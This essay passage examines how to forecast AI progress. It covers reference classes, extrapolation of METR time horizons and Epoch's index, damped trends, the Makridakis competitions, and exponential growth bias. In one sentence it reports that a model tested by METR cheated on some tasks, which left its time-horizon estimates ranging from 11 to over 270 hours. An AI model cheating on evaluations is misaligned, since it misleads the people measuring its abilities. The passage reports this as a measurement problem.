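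So the evidence supports the claim that skilled generalists can match specialists on short-range questions, but not that they usually beat them. Even matching them suggests that good method can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. It is less clear whether this extends to AI. technicalities and Yagudin thought that specialist knowledge might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, and suggested, with 40% confidence, that it might be better to look for competent specialists who enjoy forecasting.

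### AI's record of missed dates

Generalists have a further reason for caution about AI because its experts have a long record of predicting too much too soon. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A forecaster who expected each confident date for human-level AI to pass without it would have been right every time so far. Some forecasters use this record to formally estimate when AGI will arrive.

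Detailed arguments have a poor record too. One holds that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the power of a human brain. Around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that AI had recently reached the insect level. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated this to the 1970s. By the late 2010s people were again saying that the latest systems roughly matched insects and concluding that human-level AI might be close. Because the argument has sounded equally persuasive in three different decades, it shouldn't move a forecast very far.

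Some superforecasters in the XPT suspected that the AI progress of 2022 was a repeat of earlier hype. Sceptics also pointed to the internet, which had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. This is a separate argument, because a technology's economic effects can stay modest even if the technology improves quickly.

The record of missed dates has two weaknesses as a base rate. First, anything that has never happened has a perfect record of not happening, even if it is about to happen. People failed to build a working aeroplane every year until 1903. Second, the missed dates were for human-level AI or for beating a human champion, not for the next year's score on a test. Chess programs kept improving throughout the decades when Simon and Newell's prediction looked wrong. Their failure is a good reason to distrust a confident date for AGI, but it gives little reason to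 expect a rising score to stop.

### Which past cases count?

The most serious objection to the outside view is that the forecaster's choice of reference class can decide the answer. Yudkowsky calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". His example is the idea that AI will improve itself and abruptly change the world. He gives three reference classes for it, which come from the Less Wrong writer taw, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky himself.

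| Whose class | Past cases | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or bad | Nothing, since none has come true |
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | A new era in which the economy doubles every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | A change so great that predictions of continuity look absurdly cautious |

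Hanson based his figure on how much growth sped up from one era to the next. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. An outside view can therefore lead to a forecast far more dramatic than what most AI companies predict.

Yudkowsky accepts base rates for the students' essays, because this month's essay is about as similar to last month's as any two essays in the record are to each other. Self-improving AI differs from the invention of farming much more than one essay differs from another, so he regards that comparison as an analogy, and the experiments on essays and shopping are no evidence that analogies work. A contributor to a 2005 mailing-list discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, similarly argued that if the reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make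 one up and call the result an outside view.

People now also use the phrase "outside view" for things other than base rates, such as deferring to experts, extending a trend, guessing at a correction for a suspected bias, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. Each of these may be sensible in some cases. But someone who says that "the outside view" makes rapid AI progress unlikely may have counted past cases or may only find the idea strange, and the good record of base rates supports their claim only if they counted.

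Generalists can reply that they never claimed there was only one correct reference class. In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson writes that he did not present his outside view as the only or best one, and that inside and outside views are typically of about equal value. Replying to Yudkowsky, he suggested comparing the rival classes openly by asking how reliable and ambiguous each one is and how well people have predicted with it before. The essay *model combination and adjustment* recommends using several reference classes and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that someone chose the reference class.

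They can also point out that tournament forecasters face the same problem. Almost any political event belongs to many reference classes, and forecasters have no set rule for choosing among them, yet skilled forecasters choose well enough to beat simple models. People who reason from causes instead still have to decide which causes to include and how strong they are, and they can adjust those choices just as easily to reach a favourite conclusion.

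Averaging across reference classes works well when the plausible classes roughly agree. If one class of prime ministers implies a 4% chance of losing office and another implies 6%, a forecaster can average them, and even relying on the worse class would add little error. If one class implies 2% and another implies 60%, the average is 31%, but that number mostly reflects the decision to weight the two equally. Plausible classes tend to disagree widely on questions about the distant future of AI, and generalists earned their good record mostly on questions where the choice of class mattered less.

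## The case for extending the trend

A forecaster who starts from the status quo still has to choose which quantity to hold constant. People who extrapolate AI trends hold the growth rate constant, as forecasters of the Syrian refugee count should have done. If a measure has risen at a steady rate for years, a forecaster who predicts that it will stay at today's level is predicting that progress will suddenly stop, and should have a reason to expect that.

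Epoch AI applied this argument to a whole decade in a newsletter, saying that we should by default expect AI systems to change as much in the next ten years as they did in the last ten. It criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over a decade. Acemoglu started from the tasks that language models could take over and the likely savings on each. Epoch thought this relied too heavily on what the systems could already do.

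Forecasters can also expect a trend to level off too soon. Scott Alexander gives an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations has repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but the rates have kept falling at about the same pace. The UN is right that the decline must slow eventually, since birth rates can't fall forever.

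### Log scales and the causes of a trend

On an ordinary chart, the invented yearly series 10, 20, 40, 80 forms a curve that gets steeper every year. On a logarithmic (log) scale, equal ratios have equal height, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 40 to 80, and the four points lie on a straight line. If a quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is h = h₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms gives log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with a slope of 1/T, so any change in the growth rate shows up as a bend.

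METR's time horizons roughly follow such a line. METR timed software engineers on most of its tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimates 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which is about six and a half doublings in 32 months. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate time horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the steady growth comes from the data rather than the method.

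A trend is more credible if something steady is driving it. AI developers keep spending more on computing power and finding better algorithms that get more out of it. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, b, to a test score. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the score rises by b × log₁₀ g points each year, which is again a straight line. If a shortage of money cut the yearly growth in computing power from fourfold to twofold, the score would still rise, but half as fast.

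According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, computing power and time horizons both historically grew about three- to fourfold a year. Since 2024, time horizons have grown about tenfold a year, but growth in spending has not sped up to match. Computing power therefore explains the older trend better than the recent one, and anyone who extends the recent trend needs another explanation for it.

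### Three ways to extrapolate

The simplest method is to draw a line through past results and extend it. METR does this with time horizons, and Epoch AI does it with its Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering). From December 2025 to June 2026, the highest score rose from 155.1 to 162.5, or about 15 points a year, with no sign of a slowdown.

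Extrapolating a trend doesn't require a theory of how AI works, which is an advantage because nobody has a very good one. But the extrapolation leaves out whether developers can keep paying for the progress.

Another method is to forecast the inputs and then estimate what results they would produce. Epoch AI did this in a report on AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch extended the trends in computing power, electricity and training data, looked for bottlenecks in each, and judged that developers could probably overcome them. It then estimated how much better AI would become at software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Readers can check the forecast inputs, for example by asking whether utilities can build enough power stations. But the forecaster still needs a rule for converting inputs into results, and that rule usually comes from a past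 trend too.

A third group of forecasters simulates what happens when AI systems speed up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an AI system would need to do all the coding at an AI company. In the model, slower growth in chips, investment or energy can slow the trend, and AI systems that help with research can speed it up. After AI systems have taken over the research, progress may speed up or slow down, depending on whether they improve quickly enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

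The dates are very sensitive to the assumptions. With one author's settings, the model gives 2029 for the full automation of coding if the growth of time horizons itself speeds up, 2034 if growth is constant, and 2030 if it is constant at the faster rate seen since 2024. The authors' previous model, from April 2025, gave dates about three to five years earlier than the new one. They attribute the change mainly to better modelling, and much less to new evidence about AI. For instance, they hadn't realised that the old model assumed research would not get harder as it advanced. A simulation can include feedback that a straight line leaves out, but that feedback is the part supported by the least data.

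### Which years to measure

People who extrapolate from the same results can still disagree widely about the following year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives an example in a March 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The longest measured time horizon was about five hours at the start of 2026, and she wanted to forecast where it would be at the end of the year. If it doubles every T months, the forecast is 5 × 2^(12/T) hours, but T depends on which years the forecaster measures.

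| Years measured | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 118 days | 8.5-fold | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 10.8-fold | 54 hours |

Every row uses the same starting point and formula, so the choice of years explains the whole difference between two working days and more than a working week. The gap grows over time. After two years, the slowest trend gives 54 hours, which the fastest trend reaches after one year, and the fastest gives about 580 hours.

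In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low and that she probably should have extrapolated from the previous year alone. She also noticed that the five-hour system had come out in November, so she should have allowed thirteen months of growth instead of twelve. The extra month raises the three forecasts to about 18, 51 and 66 hours.

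One forecast can't show that the shortest window is usually best. A short window contains few AI systems, so a couple of unusual results can change the slope a lot. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 108.9 days to 88.6. Starting from five hours, the old estimate gives 51 hours after a year and the new one gives 87. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest systems. (In March METR corrected a modelling error that had made the time horizon of the newest system, Claude Opus 4.6, too long, so the January doubling times may be slightly too short.)

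A better way to choose the window is to ask why progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful answers. If developers can keep scaling up reinforcement learning, the recent years are the better guide. *METR Time Horizons* argues that they can't for much longer, because once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget. The post therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, although two fast years would still have left time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

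Forecasters who can't decide between an old trend and a faster new one may predict something halfway between them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that he often did this in his early forecasts, and that progress then followed the faster trend. Choosing the midpoint would have limited his error if progress had slowed down again, but instead his forecasts were too low.

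### Percentage scores

Many benchmarks report the percentage of problems an AI system solves. That percentage can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow exponentially or in a straight line for long. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

The S-shaped logistic curve shows why. A score's odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, so a score of 2% has odds of 2 to 98. If p is the score as a fraction, the curve is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the logarithm of the odds and rises at a steady rate. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04 and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, so the two steps are nearly equal. Going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. Going from 96% to 98% is exactly as big a step as going from 2% to 4%.

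Suppose an AI system scores 2% and the odds of success double every six months. Its scores will be 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%, 95% and 98%. The score gains about 2 points in the first six months, about 17 in the middle and about 2 at the end, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. A forecaster who saw only the first three scores and extended the average gain would predict about 21% two and a half years after the third score, when the actual score would be 72%. Someone who kept doubling the score itself would soon predict more than 100%.

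A benchmark can therefore make AI progress look slow when scores are near its floor and finished when they are near its ceiling. In the version of METR's formula that Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline, every doubling of a system's time horizon multiplies its odds of success by the same factor on tasks of any length. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the success rate on one-hour tasks will follow a logistic curve and flatten near 100%. Scores on a test can thus flatten while the time horizon keeps growing exponentially.

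But equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For tasks longer than METR's current ones, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply, and past data can't show which.

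### When will the curve bend?

The usual objection is that every exponential trend eventually becomes an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make this argument in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI systems and estimated that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, came on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues also suggest why growth might have looked exponential. In their second model, a system's time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for its basic abilities and one for its ability to reason. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, but reasoning was improving fast enough to keep the time horizon rising. The reasoning curve would reach its inflection point in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless another advance as important as reasoning followed. They present this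 as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say they are not trying to establish a rigorous forecast.

Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve matched past time horizons more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. This is weak evidence, because they measured the error in absolute terms, which gives the longest time horizons the most weight, while METR fitted its curve to proportional errors. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

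Later results count against the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates for the leading systems were between one and a half and two hours around June 2025, so an inflection point at that time implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling. The two-part model is harder to rule out, because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

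In reply to this kind of argument, Alexander accepts that the curve will bend and says the disagreement is about when. A modified version of the invented series shows why the date matters. Both rows below follow logistic curves that start at 10 and almost double every year at first, but their ceilings are 1,000 and 100,000.

| Ceiling | First four years | Next year | Five years on |
|---|---|---|---|
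| 1,000 | 10, 20, 39, 75 | 139 | 721 |
| 100,000 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 160 | 2,496 |

With noisy data, nobody could tell the two apart after four years. Their forecasts for the next year differ by only 13%. Knowing that some ceiling exists therefore hardly affects a short-range forecast, unless the forecaster also knows that the ceiling is close. For five years ahead, one forecast is about three and a half times the other.

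Alexander argues that people who expect a trend to bend should either explain what will bend it or use a neutral default. His default is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old when he wrote, so it had a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. However, the faster trend began only in 2024, which gives it a 50% chance of ending within two years. The result therefore still depends on which window the forecaster chooses.

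Limits on money, chips and electricity are a stronger objection, because forecasters can estimate when they will take effect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue is about $20 billion and grows about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031, so its growth must slow before then. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that developers would have to spend trillions of dollars to keep scaling up after 2030. These limits are good reasons to distrust a trend extended to 2035, but much weaker reasons to lower a forecast for 2027, unless investors anticipate the limits and cut spending early.

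The predicted slowdown in reinforcement learning, by contrast, should have started by now or should start soon. Epoch's index showed no sign of it up to June 2026. METR's chart can't settle the question because its last system is Claude Mythos, from May 2026.

### Measures that happen to be rising

An extrapolator might also have picked the measure because it was going up. METR's time horizons come from software tasks, which AI companies work especially hard on, and a chart of something AI systems still do badly would probably attract less attention. *METR Time Horizons* checks this against Epoch's index, which also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, so METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up. But the index is made of benchmarks too, and developers may put more effort into the skills that benchmarks test than into the other skills people use at work.

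The trend may not have an equivalent in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the time a person needs for a video-understanding task poorly predicts whether an AI system can do it. Another group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. AI systems may still be improving at these tasks, but a time horizon would be a poor way to measure or forecast the improvement.

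Even for software, time horizons may become a less useful measure as they get longer. Cotra points out that a one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a project that takes months is often a collection of shorter tasks. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Its measured time horizon could then rise sharply without much improvement in its underlying ability. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

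METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR described even its expanded set as nearly saturated, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures, about 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a far wider gap than the threefold one between Cotra's slowest and fastest trends.

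## How much should a trend be discounted?

A forecaster can expect a trend to continue but doubt that it will continue at the same rate. To account for that doubt, they can damp the trend so that its growth slows over time, or average the recent growth rate with an older, slower one. With either method, the hard part is choosing how much to discount the trend.

### The damped-trend rule

Everette Gardner, who worked on stock control for the US Navy, was worried about forecasts of demand for repair and maintenance parts. Forecasts that are too high usually lead to excess stock, and he wanted a more cautious way to extend a trend. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from a standard method that estimates the current level of a series, S, and its growth per step, T. The standard forecast for m steps ahead is a straight line, S + mT. They multiplied the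 growth by a damping factor, φ, at each further step:

forecast = S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × T

A φ of 1 gives the straight line again, and a φ of 0 gives a no-change forecast. Between 0 and 1, the forecast levels off at S + T × φ/(1 − φ). A φ above 1 makes the growth speed up, which Gardner and McKenzie call "probably a dangerous option" for an automatic system.

In the invented series 10, 20, 40, 80, the average increase was 23.3 a year. With a yearly φ of 0.9, the next two increases are 21 and 18.9. The damped forecast is 101 for next year and 166 for five years ahead, compared with 103 and 197 for the undamped line. The damped forecast can never pass 290.

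A computer can estimate φ by trying many values and keeping the one that would have given the best one-step forecasts of the past data. The estimate is close to 1 when the trend is steady and lower when it is erratic. In a later paper, *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie interpret φ as a measure of how persistent the trend is.

### The Makridakis competitions

The researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run several competitions that test forecasting methods on real data. In the first, published in 1982, they applied 21 automatic methods to 1,001 time series, including company sales, economic statistics and population figures. They held back the last few values of each series and compared them with the forecasts. Every method became much less accurate beyond a few steps ahead, and the methods that extended a straight line typically overshot.

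Gardner and McKenzie tried their rule on the same 1,001 series. One step ahead it made little difference, with an average error of 8.3% compared with 8.7% for the straight line. Twelve steps ahead, the rule's average error was 16.7% and the straight line's was 19.9%. The median error over all distances hardly changed, at 8.4% compared with 8.8%. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from avoiding very large misses.

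The rule was tested after the competition's results were known, which could have made it look better than it was. But *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports that a similar comparison on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition in 2000 confirmed the advantage. Gardner's later review, *Exponential smoothing*, covers the family of methods that includes the damped trend, and concludes that applying a damped trend to every series is still difficult to beat. A textbook chapter of the same name reports that exponential smoothing outperformed 92.5% of the submissions to the more recent M5 competition, although that figure isn't specific to damped trends.

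The rule can be applied to every series without damping every trend heavily, because φ can come out close to 1. In a sample of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie's program damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones, where trends were erratic, and the forecasts improved. It damped only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, and its forecasts for them were about as accurate as a straight line's. FORSYS, a rival system, damped every trend. Its median error was low, but it made some extremely large errors because its long-range forecasts fell well below the data whenever a trend was strong.

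The competitions only partly support damping AI trends. The damped trend beat a straight line, which adds the same amount at every step. For a quantity that keeps doubling, a straight line is already a very cautious forecast and needs no further damping. METR's time horizons have also grown fairly steadily, and faster since 2024, so they resemble the strongly trended yearly series more than the erratic monthly ones. Fitting φ to METR's past results would probably give a value close to 1.

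### Damping on a log scale

To damp exponential growth, a forecaster can apply the same rule to the logarithm of the quantity, so that T becomes the number of doublings per step. If a time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, the forecast for m months ahead is

h = h₀ × 2^((φ + φ² + … + φ^m)/D)

Without damping, a five-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months would go through 12/7, or 1.71, doublings in 12 months and reach 16.4 hours. With a monthly φ of 0.9, the sum in the brackets is 6.46 instead of 12, which gives 0.92 doublings and a horizon of about 9.5 hours.

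A damping factor is easier to judge by how long it takes to halve the growth rate. A factor of 0.9 applied every month, for example, compounds to halve the growth rate in less than seven months.

| Monthly factor | Growth rate halves in | After 1 year | After 2 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 16.4 hours | 53.8 hours | None |
| 0.992 | 7 years | 15.4 hours | 42.8 hours | About 770,000 hours |
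| 0.98 | 2.9 years | 14.2 hours | 32.3 hours | 640 hours |
| 0.95 | 13.5 months | 11.9 hours | 18.9 hours | 33 hours |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 9.5 hours | 11.4 hours | 12.2 hours |

The factor of 0.992 would suit someone who, loosely following Lindy's law, expects a trend that has lasted seven years to take another seven to lose half its speed. It lowers the forecast by only 6% after one year and 20% after two.

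A factor of 0.9 now looks much too low. It implies that the time horizon will never exceed 12.2 hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out three months after the five-hour system, was about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but most of the total growth a forecast allows shouldn't happen in its first three months.

The length of a step also matters. A factor of 0.9 gives 14.6 hours after a year if it is applied once a year, and 9.5 hours if it is applied every month. Someone who says only that they damped a trend by 10% hasn't given enough information for others to reproduce the forecast.

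### Averaging an old growth rate with a new one

If growth has recently sped up, a forecaster may trust the long-run trend but doubt that the new rate will last. Cotra faced this problem when choosing which period to use for extrapolating time horizons. In his early forecasts, Todd used a rate midway between the old trend and the new one.

"Splitting the difference" between an old trend and a new one gives different forecasts depending on what is averaged. Suppose the time horizon is now five hours, and it doubled every seven months for years but has lately doubled every four. After a year, the old trend gives 16 hours and the new one gives 40. Averaging those two forecasts gives 28 hours, averaging the doubling times (to 5.5 months) gives 23, and averaging the growth rates (1.7 and 3 doublings a year) gives 26. Averaging the growth rates gives the midpoint on a log scale and is usually the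 best choice for something that grows by doubling.

The two rates don't have to count equally. When a trend is uncertain, as Harvey and Reimers explain, a forecaster minimises the expected error by taking a weighted average of that trend and the typical one. In the simplest statistical version, the weight on the recent rate is

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the likely error in the measured recent rate, and τ is how far the true rate is likely to have moved from the old one. Suppose the true rate could easily have moved by one doubling a year, so τ is 1. If the measurement could be off by about half a doubling a year (σ = 0.5), the recent rate gets 80% of the weight and the forecast is 33 hours. If it could be off by two doublings a year (σ = 2), the recent rate gets 20% and the forecast is 20 hours.

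Few data points and noisy measurements both make σ larger, so they are reasons to rely more on the old rate. Halving the length of the window makes the likely error in the growth rate about 2.8 times as large if new results arrive at a constant pace, because there are fewer points and they span less time.

Climate scientists have long argued about short-term temperature trends. RealClimate (2013), a climate science website, warned that the trend over 15 years was neither robust nor predictive of longer-term trends. It cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had found that trends from short records are very sensitive to their start and end dates. The National Academies' *Frontiers in Decadal Climate Variability* (2016) describes a workshop on whether warming had slowed in the early 2000s. The answer depended on the timescale and the method, and one team had suggested that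 the slowdown came from remaining biases in the data.

A plausible cause for the change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, makes τ larger and justifies giving the recent rate more weight. In the climate case, greenhouse gases were still accumulating, which was a good reason to keep trusting the older trend.

Averaging and damping differ more over longer forecasts because an averaged rate stays constant. A forecaster can also combine them by letting growth fade from the recent rate towards the old one. In the table, the fading rows use a monthly factor of 0.9. In the fourth row, this factor applies only to growth above the old rate.

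| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Recent trend continues | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Average of the two growth rates | 26 hours | 131 hours |
| Recent rate fades towards the old rate | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Recent rate fades towards zero | 15 hours | 21 hours |

Someone who suspects that the recent burst is temporary should let growth fade towards the old rate. Letting it fade towards zero assumes that the old trend will end too. In this example, that gives a lower forecast than extending the old trend, so a forecaster who had been extending the old trend would predict less progress after learning that progress had sped up.

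### Exponential growth bias

Many people discount trends by feel. Economists Stango and Zinman call the resulting error exponential growth bias, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes this definition and adds that even people with an advanced education in mathematics make the mistake.

In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and asked them to predict its value five years later. For the same series, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives the answer as 22,026 if the index keeps growing by the same factor.

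In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers report that participants seemed to understand that the series grew by a constant factor but used a factor that was much too small. If the true yearly factor is e^b, they behaved as if it were α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the prediction is about 400, less than a fiftieth of the exponential answer.

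Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve and 20 seconds for each problem. The students with more points did worse. For the curve that runs from 3 to 148, the exponential continuation was about 8,100, but the equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers imply typical predictions of about 780 from three points, 440 from five and 320 from seven. The researchers attribute this to people looking at the differences between neighbouring points, which are smaller when there are more points. The students therefore discounted the trend more when they had more evidence for it, which is the opposite of what the formula for weights recommends. People who follow AI through frequent small updates might make the same mistake.

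Some low answers are defensible, because five numbers can't prove that growth is exponential. The simplest polynomial curve through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches only about 2,600 where the exponential reaches 8,100. Jones (1984) argues in *Perception of inflation* that people extend polynomials rather than a weakened exponential. But polynomials matched the students' answers only when the students saw three points. With five or seven points, their answers were far below even the polynomial. The students were also told to assume that the process would continue uninhibited.

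Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the classic experiment flawed and objects to how often scientists cited it during the COVID-19 pandemic. But that experiment isn't the only evidence for the bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants were precise and largely unbiased on straight lines, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they pointed to a place on the graph or gave a number. People also don't seem to notice their errors. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, paid participants for accuracy and found that the participants strongly overestimated how good their answers were.

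The way a question describes growth makes a large difference. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which people estimated the size of an outbreak. Some saw a daily growth rate and others saw the equivalent doubling time. (The true answers match an outbreak that starts with 974 cases and grows for 30 days.)

| Description of growth | True answer | Median answer | Share of answers with the bias |
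|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Doubling times helped a lot, but when growth was fast, the median estimate was still only about a quarter of the true answer. METR and others usually describe AI trends by their doubling times, so their readers probably make smaller errors than the classic experiments suggest. Using a calculator to work out the number of doublings avoids the arithmetical part of the problem.

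### Is damping an error or an adaptation?

In some experiments, people damp straight lines too. Psychologists have traditionally explained this as anchoring, in which people start from the last value and don't move far enough from it. Harvey and Reimers tested anchoring against two other explanations. People might be drifting towards the average of the trends they saw earlier in the experiment, or they might have learned from life that most growth fades.

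In the first experiment, the 662 participants included in the analysis saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and clicked to predict the next eight. They underestimated most of the steeper curves, as expected, but overestimated curves that were already flattening. Anchoring can't explain the overestimates, because someone who stays too close to the last value should always predict too little growth. In the second experiment, which offered payment for accuracy, participants made similar errors with straight lines, predicting too much growth for shallow slopes and too little for steep ones.

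Participants also gave lower forecasts for the same curve when the other curves in the experiment were flatter. To test whether this fully explained the results, Harvey and Reimers ran a third experiment in which each person saw only one graph. The 965 people in the analysis still damped straight and accelerating trends and predicted too much growth for flattening ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people form an idea of normal growth from everyday experience and pull their forecasts towards it.

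People could reasonably have learned to expect trends to flatten. Animal populations, tumours and new technologies often follow S-curves, and forecasts that damped the trend did well in the Makridakis competitions. Harvey and Reimers also cite a 1983 study by Keren, in which Canadians and Israelis predicted food prices that had been rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the trend much less than the Canadians did.

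The evidence is mixed on whether people adjust for noise correctly. Participants in Harvey and Reimers's experiments generally pulled their forecasts further towards normal growth when the data were noisier, as they should under the formula for weights. But in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 18 series to 350 business students and compared their forecasts with a standard regression. The students' forecasts differed from the regression's in how they responded to the trend, but not in how they responded to the amount of randomness, so the students don't seem to have damped noisier trends more.

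Even if damping is an adaptation, people may damp a particular trend by the wrong amount. Those who learned about growth from prices, sales and populations will tend to treat an AI trend the same way. They will discount it too much if it lasts longer than most, just as the Canadians' experience would have misled them in Israel.

### Early COVID-19 forecasts

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Those days had already passed, so an expectation that growth would fade in the future can't explain these answers, and at least part of the damping was an error.

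Specialists also underestimated the early growth. Zhao (2021) reviewed research from the first weeks of the pandemic and reanalysed some of the published studies. Many epidemiologists use compartmental models, which divide a population into groups such as people who could catch a disease and people who have it. Zhao found that such models had dramatically underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing, and that a simple plot of the data would have revealed the poor fit. The researchers had very small datasets, which would normally be a good reason for caution about a trend, but a forecaster who plotted the same data and extended the line would have done better.

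Over a few months, however, steady exponential growth was a terrible forecast. An outbreak that starts with 974 cases and doubles every three days reaches a million cases in 30 days and exceeds the world's population in 69. The growth rate had to fall within weeks, so it was useful to ask what would make it fall and when.

Epidemiologists track the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when it is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. *Social Distancing, Vaccination and Evolution of COVID-19 Transmission Rates in Europe* (Chudik, Pesaran and Rebucci, 2022) attributes changes in this number to voluntary and compulsory distancing, vaccination and new mutations. People stayed at home partly because they had seen cases rising, so the growth in cases helped to end itself.

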